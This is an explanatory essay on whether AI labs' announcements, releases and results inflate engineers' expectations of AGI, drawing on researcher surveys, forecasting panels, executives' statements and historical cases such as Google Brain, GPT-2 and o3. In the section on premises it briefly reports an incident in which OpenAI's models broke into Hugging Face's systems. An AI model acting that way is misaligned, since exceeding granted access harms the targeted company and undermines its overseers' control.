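# Whether announcements by AI companies feed engineers' belief in AGI

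## The claim and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. Many engineers and researchers expect someone to build it, some within a few years. One common explanation is that they come to believe this because leaders of large technology companies announce that AGI is near and the companies' laboratories publish one striking result after another. Earlier versions of this explanation were about OpenAI and Google's research team Google Brain. Today it is usually about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

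One example comes from Google. In August 2026, Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and had led Google's combined AI lab since 2023, stepped down as the lab's chief executive to become its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, published the messages they had sent to staff that day in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis wrote of AGI that "like many of you, I feel it is close at hand". The news site Axios, in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, reported that Google's leaders had signaled that AGI was within reach, and called the upheaval "the clearest institutional evidence yet" that the people building AI see something extraordinary coming. Axios also quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had said on a podcast in July, "We are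 now, like, in the singularity."

Other coverage of the same event described a company in difficulty. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Alphabet shares fell about 5% on the news and that Gemini 3.5 Pro, Google's next flagship model, was months behind its June target. In *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (Axios, 2026), former Google researchers took the changes as a sign of decline. Hassabis's message contained no new result and no date or definition for AGI, and it ended by praising Google's position as a business. Readers learned what he feels and that he thinks many of his staff feel the same, but they could not check from the message whether he was right.

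### AGI, superintelligence and timelines

People mean different things by AGI, and a single company may use several definitions. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's later *Planning for AGI and beyond* defined it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system could meet the Charter's definition while lacking abilities that nobody pays for. The later definition is looser because it mentions neither work nor autonomy and does not specify how to measure "generally smarter".

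OpenAI also needed a legal definition of AGI, because Microsoft, its largest investor, was to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause's wording over seven years. According to press reports it cites, a 2023 agreement equated AGI with systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI, and in April 2026 they dropped the clause.

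Some of the confusion comes from treating two scales as one. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, separates generality, the range of things a system can do, from how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but useless for anything else. The first large language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text, were barely articulate but could attempt almost any task a user could describe. For that reason, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that "We got AGI when we started to have language". Joscha Bach, another early proponent of the idea of AGI, thinks today's machines still fall short because a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet or use vast computing power to answer a simple question.

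Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. In principle it is well beyond AGI, though Agüera y Arcas observes that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) states OpenAI's mission in terms of AGI and warns against a handful of companies controlling superintelligence, but defines neither term. "Singularity" is even less precise, since some writers use it for the moment when AI surpasses people and others for the moment when AI begins to speed up its own development. The second idea is close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces its more capable successors. Axios pointed out in August that the industry had not fully achieved this, because people still chose the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure.

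OpenAI's release of its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how loosely a company can use the term AGI. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reported that the company thought the model likely marked the onset of AGI, and that its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, drew on another reporter's account of the same briefing, in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman described the term as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. Brockman's words don't require so harsh a conclusion, since a person can sincerely believe in a vaguely defined milestone. Still, an engineer convinced by that briefing that AGI had arrived would hold a belief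 that is very hard to test. Surveys of researchers also define AGI in different ways, so their figures need careful interpretation.

A timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI will arrive, usually the year by which they give it a 50% chance. Company leaders tend to be less exact. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported in May that Hassabis expected AGI around 2030 and thought 2029 was possible. *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026), from the AI newsletter Latent Space, reported in August that Altman estimated OpenAI would declare AGI achieved internally by that December. The gap of three years or more may reflect different views of the technology, but the two men may also be predicting different events.

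Leaders choose such words with an audience in mind. Hassabis closed Google's developer conference in May 2026 by saying humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". He told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that he and his colleagues had "debated it back and forth" beforehand. He described some of his terms to Axios as "a little bit provocative", and said he wanted governments, economists and the public to prepare with more urgency. He may well believe every word, but his account means that the strength of the language reflects the effect he wanted as well as the evidence he had.

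### The companies

Jeff Dean, Greg Corrado and Andrew Ng started Google Brain in 2011 to work on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. In 2012 the team trained a large network on 10 million images from YouTube videos, and it learned to recognize cats without being told which images contained them. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind most of today's large language models. In April 2023 Google merged the Brain team with DeepMind, a London company it had bought in 2014, to form Google DeepMind. In a message to staff published in *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis wrote of the "bold and responsible development of general AI" but did not indicate when such AI might come. Three years later Hassabis told the same lab that AGI was close.

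OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. It is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Its release of ChatGPT in November 2022 sped up the current AI boom. Its public tone has also changed. The Charter includes the sentence "The timeline to AGI remains uncertain", which is much more cautious than Altman's remark about the singularity.

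A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable AI models. In late 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and was founded by former OpenAI staff, clearly qualify. The limits of the category are less clear. Musk's xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek compete with these three, and Google was under pressure from OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026. Researchers also move between the labs. Nolan reported that Google had lost Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of its Gemini models, to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. So a lab's announcement reaches people who used to work there and may be able to judge it from experience.

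### Who the engineers are

The word "engineers" can refer to at least three groups, and they stand at different distances from the labs:

- Research staff at the frontier labs train and test models before the public sees them. Many also own part of their employer, so they gain if outsiders share their expectations.
- Academic machine-learning researchers know the methods well, but for the most part they learn what the labs have done from papers, releases and former students.
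- Ordinary software developers are by far the largest group. They may use AI tools every day without ever having trained a model, and what they hear about AGI probably reaches them through news, social media and colleagues.

Most of the evidence on belief in AGI concerns lab staff and academic researchers, but the popular form of the claim is often about developers who do other work, such as maintaining a bank's payment system. The evidence is thinnest for these developers, and extending findings about the other groups to them is risky. They might be easier to impress because they are less equipped to judge an announcement, or harder to impress because they have watched the tools fail on real work.

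### What it means to feed a belief

An announcement can start a belief in someone who had none, but company announcements cannot fully explain belief in AGI, because the belief is older than the companies. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, dates the term to 1997 and its revival by companies such as OpenAI to the 2010s. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term, told Musser that in the 1990s people thought anyone who talked of building thinking machines was "a nutcase". Some early believers went on to found the labs. Hassabis, for example, told his staff that he had been working towards AGI his whole life. A developer who had never heard of AGI before ChatGPT may have come to believe in it quite differently.

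Announcements can also strengthen a belief that someone already holds. A person who gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2035 might raise that to 40% after reading about a new model, or might keep the same probability and move the date earlier. This is the easiest of the possible effects to study, since a researcher can ask the same people for their estimates before and after an announcement.

An announcement can also preserve an existing belief. Suppose an engineer expected AGI by 2025, saw the year pass, and would have lost interest if a company had not promised it for 2028. Critics often have this effect in mind. The AI Now Institute argues that "asserting that AGI is always on the horizon" serves the market by sustaining investment in data centres and computing power. The effect on belief is very hard to observe because the engineer believes the same thing before and after the promise.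 To detect it, a researcher would have to estimate what the engineer would have believed without the promise.

### The premises

Set out in steps, the claim has three premises, to which critics of the companies add a fourth:

1. Belief in AGI is common among engineers.
2. The belief moves when the labs announce or publish something.
3. The announcements and results cause that movement.
4. The belief moves further than the evidence warrants.

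Engineers' belief in AGI may grow after a company's announcement without the announcement being the cause. Latent Space's editors wrote that they normally avoid AGI timelines as "ill defined and unaccountable", and took them up in August 2026 because of what OpenAI's leaders had just said. Those statements plainly changed what the newsletter covered, but that doesn't show whether its readers changed their minds, or why. Hassabis told Axios that his own confidence was growing because of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves: "We can see agents really happening now". Engineers who use those agents at work can see this too, so their timelines might shorten in the same month as a chief executive's speech because the agents prompted both.

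The claim also combines announcements, which outsiders often cannot check, with results, which they can. If only results affect engineers' beliefs, the claim is just that people who follow AI respond to progress in AI, which is unsurprising. It is an interesting claim about companies to the extent that their announcements affect those beliefs beyond the effect of their results.

The AI Now Institute offers two main arguments for the premise that belief in AGI goes further than the evidence. The first is that the companies have a motive to exaggerate, because they "constantly assert that AGI is months or weeks away" and this assertion is central to how they attract investment. The second is that many experts disagree. In a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very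 unlikely to produce AGI. Neither argument is enough alone. A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to check a company's claims, but the claims may still be true. The survey question covered only one route to AGI, so a respondent could reject that route and still expect AGI soon by another. The association also published the figures in March 2025, well before the models that prompted the statements of 2026.

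Belief in AGI could be common, and could change because of the labs' output, and still be no stronger than the evidence supports. Nearly everyone who expects a solar eclipse on a certain day expects it because astronomers announced it. Their belief is justified because astronomers can calculate eclipses and have a long record of being right. Whether a belief caused by an announcement is reasonable depends on how good the source is and how much the believer's view changed in response.

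Both kinds of case occurred in the summer of 2026. OpenAI told officials in Washington that Astra, then unreleased, had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. An engineer who waited for the proofs, checked some of them and then shortened their AGI timeline by a year would have been influenced by a lab, but perhaps by about the right amount. Altman's remark about the singularity gave engineers much less evidence. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reported an outside expert's objection that an incident in which OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face did not prove that the singularity had arrived. An engineer who shortened their timeline by a year because of the remark alone would fit the critics' description. An engineer who treats everything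 the labs publish as salesmanship, including proofs, will make the opposite error and adjust their timeline too little.

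## What it means to believe in AGI, and who believes it

The premise that many engineers believe in AGI combines several beliefs. The weakest is that someone could eventually build it. A more specific one is that it will arrive by a certain date. People may also believe that present methods will produce AGI, above all training large language models with more data and computing power. And some believe that AGI is worth staking a career on, by joining a lab or working to make the technology safe.

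Anyone who expects AGI by 2035 must also think it possible, but need not hold any of the other beliefs. In February 2025 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the news agency AFP that the field would not reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (large language models), as Barfield (2025) reported in *Startups and academics clash*. LeCun held one of the most senior research posts in the industry, yet he rejected the method his competitors relied on most. His remark left open whether and when another method could succeed.

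A person's career is an especially poor guide to when they expect AGI to arrive. Sean Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a program on the future of AI at Cambridge, told Barfield that even if the lab leaders are too optimistic, people should take AGI seriously because "it would be the biggest thing that would ever happen". On that reasoning, an engineer who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2035 might spend a career working on it. A colleague who thinks the chance is 90% might keep maintaining the bank's payment system. Strong belief can also lead people to leave the labs. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).

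Company leaders talk mostly about when AGI will arrive and how well their methods are working, so their announcements would be most likely to feed engineers' beliefs about those two things. Several of the best-known surveys did not measure those beliefs.

### Whether AGI is inevitable

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. They collected 4,260 usable responses in June and July 2024, a response rate of about 4%. Of these respondents, 51% agreed or strongly agreed that "artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable", 24% disagreed, and 25% chose neither.

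The statement had no date, so someone who expected AGI in 2028 and someone who expected it in 2300 could both agree with it. The researchers also deliberately left AGI undefined because its meaning is contested. "Inevitable" is a stronger word than "possible", so a researcher who thought AGI feasible but expected war or regulation to prevent it might disagree with the statement. The 51% figure therefore probably underestimates how many respondents thought AGI possible, and it doesn't show how many expected it soon.

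News coverage made the result look more precise than it was. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) explained AGI as a system that performs on par with or better than humans at most tasks, a definition the respondents had not seen. The article did note that the question had no timeline and that the answers came before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they reply. Researchers might answer differently today.

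The sample also has limits. About 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the questionnaire was available only in English. O'Donovan and colleagues assume that people interested in such questions were more likely to reply. With a response rate this low, the true figure among AI researchers could be well above or below half.

Among researchers who rejected AGI's inevitability, 10% named hype as their biggest worry about AI, compared with 2% of those who accepted it. This fits the critics' view that the field is divided by how much people trust the companies' promises, but doubt about AGI could be the cause of that distrust rather than its result. Researchers in firms were also more likely than others to name hype, by 7% to 4%. This is some evidence against the idea that working in industry makes people credulous, although few of these firms can have been frontier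 labs.

### Whether present methods will reach it

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people about how AGI might be reached, and 76% doubted that scaling would achieve it. The survey accompanied a study of the state of the field by 24 experienced researchers. Its respondents were much closer to universities than to the frontier labs. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 67% came from academia and 53% from North America.

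Reporters also changed the meaning of this result. The Decoder's headline was about language models, but the question was about "current AI approaches" in general. Barfield contrasted the figure with a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AGI "could come as early as 2026", although the respondents had judged a method rather than predicted a date.

It is also hard to tell what respondents counted as a current approach. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists four sources of recent progress: pretraining, which teaches a model to predict text; reinforcement learning, which then rewards it for good answers; extra computing power when the model is used, which lets it work on a problem for longer; and software around the model, which turns it into an agent that can use tools. A respondent who thought of scaling as pretraining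 alone could easily have answered "very unlikely" and still had high hopes for all four together.

The two surveys are compatible if belief in AGI covers more than one view. If one group of researchers had answered both questions with the same percentages, 51% would think AGI inevitable and 76% would doubt that scaling could produce it. Those figures add up to 127%, so at least 27% would have to hold both views. The surveys had different samples, so 27% is an illustration and not an estimate, but it shows how common LeCun's combination of views could be.

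### When AGI will arrive

The clearest evidence on dates comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute set up in 2025 to collect monthly forecasts. Its experts include leading computer scientists, staff of AI companies, economists and policy researchers. Superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in past forecasting tournaments, answer the same questions, as does a sample of the American public. At the panel's launch, fewer than half of the experts were computer scientists or worked in the AI industry, so the expert median does not represent engineers alone. This is less of a problem because the institute found few differences between the professions in the first three rounds.

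In the eighth round, between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the panelists forecast AGI directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines it as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job.
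- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

A footnote to the same article gives a different definition: the first year in which a commercial system beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best person is harder than beating the 90th percentile, but the footnote sets no limit on cost. Two panelists who agreed about the technology could therefore have given different years.

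The institute first asked panelists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed. The median was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. It then asked what year they expected this to happen, assuming it would. The median was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

These years are easy to misread as timelines in the usual sense, but they leave out the 20% probability that the panel will not recognise AGI this century. Multiplying each conditional figure by 0.8 gives a rough overall probability:

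| By the year | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Rough overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, in the late 2050s. This calculation is approximate because it combines the medians of two separate answers, which may have come from different people. Even so, the typical expert's timeline was probably several years later than the headline figure of 2050.

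Comparisons with other surveys need care, because small changes in a question can greatly change the answers. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The researchers' expected date moved by decades depending on whether the question concerned tasks or occupations. AI Impacts acknowledges in its *FAQ* that answers in this series of surveys are sensitive to such framing.

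LEAP also repeated a question from its first round, in the summer of 2025, about AI's effect on society by 2040 rather than about AGI. Panelists used a ten-point scale on which credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. After nine months of new models, the average among people who answered both times had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. About three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first forecast, while 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

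### How far experts differ from lab leaders

Experts do not simply repeat the labs' dates. In May 2026, as LEAP's eighth round was ending, Demis Hassabis expected AGI around 2030, and Sam Altman soon afterwards spoke of declaring it by December. The median expert thought there was only about a one in five chance of AGI by 2039. Different definitions may explain part of the gap. LEAP's definition covers every non-physical occupation and has a cost limit, and its question also requires most of the panel to agree, whereas a company can declare AGI by its own standard.

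The gap was already there in the first three rounds, which the institute published in 2025. It compared the experts' forecasts with public statements by Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Elon Musk, and found that most of the forecasts fell far short of the statements. Amodei, for example, had warned that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20% within one to five years. The median expert expected white-collar employment to grow 2% by 2030, more slowly than the existing trend.

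That is good evidence against the crudest version of the claim, in which people who follow AI take their timelines from chief executives, but it does not rule out a weaker influence. An expert who would have said 2070 might say 2050 after years of hearing confident predictions, and that would still be twenty years later than the labs' dates. Some panelists' dates are also much closer to the companies' than the median is.

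One of the questions behind the original comparison had a flaw. Panelists read three descriptions of the world at the end of 2030. In the "slow progress" scenario, AI could handle roughly half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person about eight hours, and household robots could make coffee in some modern homes. In the "rapid progress" scenario, AI could outcompete any human software engineer and independently develop cures for cancer. Panelists then predicted what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that each description best matched reality. The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose rapid progress, and the institute reported this as a 23% chance that rapid progress would happen.

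A critic objected that even the slow scenario required a great deal of progress, and that panelists who expected less had no other option to choose. One of the institute report's authors replied that the wording "best matching" also covered slower outcomes, and that some panelists had thought the slow scenario already achieved. The reply is reasonable, but a scale whose lowest option assumes that much progress may still push people towards higher expectations.

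The other objection was that a share of votes is not a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. Similarly, one expert might be sure that 23% of the panel would choose rapid progress, while another might see a 23% chance of a transformation so obvious that the whole panel would choose it. Both would write down 23%. The institute accepted this, and by early December 2025 it had reworded its report to state that the average expert thought 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario.

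The correction removes one piece of evidence for the gap between experts and lab leaders but doesn't affect the rest. The employment forecast did not depend on the scenarios. The 2026 AGI question asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, so its 80% is an actual probability, though the event being predicted is still the panel's verdict.

The experts disagree with the labs, but their forecasts have not been more accurate. In an earlier round, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the problems on a difficult programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after that round closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the test's problems, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd, who compared forecasts with 18 months of progress,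 found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress and that company leaders had overestimated it only slightly. These forecasts covered months or a few years, so they can't settle whether 2030 or 2050 is the better guess for AGI. They do give a reason not to trust the later date more merely because it comes from people outside the labs.

### What researchers want done about it

Survey questions about what the field should pursue come closest to measuring the career belief. Researchers' answers to them show much less enthusiasm for AGI than the bare majority who think it inevitable might suggest. In the association's survey, 77% preferred pursuing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, while 23% preferred pursuing AGI directly. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, respondents who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to want AI developed as quickly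 as possible. Tech Brew reported that only 29% of the whole sample wanted this, while about 40% did not.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a more recent survey favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In 2024, when O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers for their greatest worry, only about 3% named existential risk, far fewer than named malicious use, misinformation or job losses. Researchers with those more common worries might favor this without expecting AGI at all, so supporting a slowdown doesn't show that they believe AGI is imminent.

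Public statements are no easier to interpret. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which contains the claim that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". The signatories took the possibility seriously enough to ask the American government for help preparing for it. But the claim is about what the companies believe, and an employee could have signed as a precaution while privately expecting automation to take much longer.

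### Ordinary developers

None of these surveys sampled ordinary software developers as a group. O'Donovan and colleagues recruited people who had published AI papers, and about 95% of their respondents had jobs that mostly or somewhat involved AI. LEAP's industry experts are specialists too. A developer who builds booking systems or maintains databases could have taken part only through LEAP's public sample, which doesn't separate developers from people in other occupations.

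One way to guess at developers' views is to place them somewhere between those of AI specialists and the public. O'Donovan and colleagues interpret their results as support for "distance lends enchantment", the idea that people further from a technology are less aware of its uncertainties. If so, developers might be more confident of AGI than researchers are. But the same study found researchers far more hopeful about AI than the British public. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public in a 2023 survey.

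LEAP's forecasts show a similar pattern. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. In LEAP's first three rounds, the public had predicted less progress than the experts on 71% of the questions. People further from AI research generally seem to expect less progress, which would make belief in near-term AGI rarer among developers than among AI specialists.

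The guess could easily be wrong, because many developers, unlike most of the public, see at work how well or badly AI handles programming.

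## How much an announcement, a release or a result proves

A developer who tries a new model on the code they maintain can learn things about it that they could not learn from a press release. How far a company's statement should change anyone's expectations of AGI depends largely on how much of it outsiders can check. By that measure, what the labs put out falls into four kinds:

- An announcement is a company's statement about what it has done, has or expects, which outsiders may be unable to check.
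- A release makes a model available, so that outsiders can try it on tasks of their own choosing.
- A result is a specific finding or achievement, reported in enough detail for others to judge or check it.
- A forecast is an executive's prediction of what AI will do by some later time. Nobody can check it when the executive makes it, and people can check it later only if it came with a date and a definition.

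The same model often passes through several of these stages. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google DeepMind's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu (2026), announced the company's latest model on September 30 as "rolling out soon". In a second post on October 13, Kavukcuoglu opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. In the thirteen days between the posts, most engineers could rely only on what other people said the model could do.

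### Cases that are hard to sort

On the day Google announced the model, the independent testing company Artificial Analysis published *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which gave it 53 points on the company's index of AI ability. That was level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's previous model of the same class. The score is stronger evidence than one from Google's own staff would be, because the tester chose the questions and had no model to sell. But only selected users had access for the first thirteen days, so few people could repeat the test until October 13. If a lab tests its own unreleased model and publishes only the score, that score counts as an announcement.

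Mathematical proofs are easier to trust because any mathematician who can follow the argument can check it without relying on the company that announced it. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI credited its model GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, and linked to the proof. The conjecture is that if a network stays connected when any one link is cut, it contains a set of loops that together run along each link exactly twice. When someone writes a proof in a formal language, a computer program can check every step, and a reader only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

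A proof is still a result if it comes from an internal model that nobody outside the lab can use. But the lab is making an announcement when it says whether the model had help, how much computing power it used, or how many other problems it failed to solve. These details may not matter to a mathematician, but they matter a great deal to an engineer estimating when AGI will arrive.

A demonstration video can look like direct observation but give viewers much less evidence. In December 2023 Google published a video in which its first Gemini model seemed to chat aloud with a person who was drawing and moving objects in front of a camera. Google had given the model still frames and typed prompts, as the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson reported that week. The video's description did disclose that Google had cut the delays and shortened the answers. Viewers saw output from the model, but they couldn't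 tell how many tries it had taken or what instructions the model had received. Such a video counts as an announcement unless the company also publishes enough for someone else to repeat the demonstration.

### Google Brain, 2012 to 2017

Google Brain's best-known work came with papers, so most of it counts as results. When the findings were overstated, it was usually in headlines about the papers.

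The 2012 network that learned to detect cats had about a billion connections, and Google trained it for three days on 16,000 processor cores. Quoc Le, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues described it in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*. The unit that responded most strongly to cats detected whether a picture contained one with about 75% accuracy, compared with about 65% for answering "no cat" every time. After further training with labelled pictures, the network sorted images into some 20,000 categories with 15.8% accuracy, a 70% relative improvement on the previous best.

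Google's blog post about the work had "large-scale brain simulations" in its title, and Jeff Dean told *The New York Times* that the system "basically invented the concept of a cat". An engineer who read only the newspaper would not have learned that the cat unit was wrong a quarter of the time. Large neural networks went on to work very well, though at first by learning from labelled data. Later in 2012, three researchers in Toronto won the main image-recognition contest with a network trained on labelled pictures, using two graphics processors. The following year, a Stanford group that included Andrew Ng trained a network as big as Google's on just three machines. Learning without labels became important again with large language models.

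In September 2016 Yonghui Wu, Mike Schuster and colleagues published *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*. People who compared the new system's translations of isolated, fairly simple sentences with those of Google's older system found 60% fewer errors on average. The paper's subtitle was about "bridging the gap" between human and machine translation, and reporters wrote that the system was almost as good as a person. Two months later Google researchers showed that one network trained on several languages could translate between two of them, such as Japanese and Korean, without any training examples for that pair. They suggested that the network might have formed a shared internal representation of meaning. Some news sites reported this as an AI inventing its own secret language.

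Google began using the new system for Chinese-to-English translation in its public service on the day it announced the system, so anyone could test the claims by typing in a sentence. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter did so for a 2018 article in *The Atlantic*. He wrote a short passage about a couple who own two of everything, his and hers. In French, the word for "his" or "her" agrees with the thing owned rather than the owner, and the program's translation lost the distinction between his things and hers. The system was much better than the one it replaced, as Google had said, but it still failed at things a human translator would find easy.

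The 2017 work sounded closest to AGI because it was about AI that designs AI. Barret Zoph and Quoc Le had one network propose designs for other networks. Their software built and trained each proposed network, measured its accuracy on a set of small images, and used that accuracy as the reward for the first network, which learned to propose better designs. They tried 12,800 designs on 800 graphics processors. The best one had an error rate of 3.65%, about a tenth of a percentage point lower than the best comparable design by people. Google presented the project as AutoML at its developer conference in May 2017. In November it reported a design that beat the best published score on a much larger image test by 1.2 percentage points. Journalists then wrote headlines saying that Google's AI had built an AI better than any made by humans.

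People had chosen the building blocks, the rules for combining them and the measure of success. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that picking designs at random from a set of options like this, with sensible shortcuts in training, worked about as well as several of the leading search methods, so much of the credit belonged to the people who had chosen the options. Google turned AutoML into a product, but the design that mattered most for the next decade was the Transformer, which people had designed themselves.

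### GPT-2 and o3

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, in February 2019. The main result in its paper was that the model beat the best earlier scores on seven of eight language tests without specific training for them. But OpenAI withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion adjustable values, because it feared people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released only a version less than a tenth of that size. Several newspapers reported that the model was too dangerous to release.

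OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November 2019, when it wrote that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. By then Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer science graduates, had built and published a copy using about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI's concern about misuse may well have been sincere, and a staged release is a reasonable way to handle a danger of unknown size. But for nine months the model's reputation depended partly on a decision by OpenAI that outsiders could not evaluate. Once outsiders had the model, they found that it wrote fluent paragraphs but lost coherence over longer texts.

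OpenAI's o3 is a better documented case because an outside nonprofit, ARC Prize, ran the test. ARC Prize maintains the ARC-AGI tests, sets of visual puzzles that are easy for people and have been hard for AI systems. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a pattern on a colored grid, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* reports that GPT-4o had scored 5% on the first version of the test in 2024 and that o1-preview, an early reasoning model, had scored 21%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% on 100 puzzles that were not public, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power.

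The same post gave readers nearly all the information they needed to judge the result cautiously. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public practice puzzles. The model made six attempts per puzzle in the cheaper setting and 1,024 in the expensive one. ARC Prize later estimated the cost at about $26 and $4,560 per puzzle, respectively; a person would do one for about $5. The post called o3 "a genuine breakthrough" and warned that "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated". It also said that o3 was not AGI, because it still failed on some very easy tasks.

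The o3 model that OpenAI released in April 2025 was different from the one that earned the December scores. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI had adapted the public version for chat and products, had not trained it directly on the puzzles, and did not offer the computing power used in December. It scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at its medium one, but under 3% on a harder second version of the test.

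An engineer who shortened their timeline in December because of the 87.5% was reacting to a system that the public never got. Still, the December result was accurate, and 53% was about ten times GPT-4o's score from the year before. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that by December 2026 four teams had also passed 85% on the harder test, with programs that anyone can download and run. People who concluded in April 2025 that o3 had been mere hype were right that the released product fell short of the system announced in December, but wrong about where the technology was heading.

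### How far a result should move a belief

Bayes' rule is a formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. In its simplest form it uses odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false:

*odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI will arrive within ten years, which is odds of 1 to 4. A lab then reports a striking result. The engineer estimates that such a result had an 80% chance of appearing by now if AGI is that near, and a 40% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 80/40, or 2. Multiplying the odds by 2 gives 2 to 4, so the probability rises from 20% to 33%.

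An astonishing result can still have a likelihood ratio close to 1, if it would have been about as likely with AGI far away as with AGI near. In the same post as the o3 scores, ARC Prize mentioned that a large combination of cheap, specialised programs from its public contest could reach 81% on its private puzzles. Nobody thought those programs were close to AGI, so their score was a reason to treat a high score on that test as weaker evidence than it looked. But o3 was a more general system, so its score deserved more weight than theirs.

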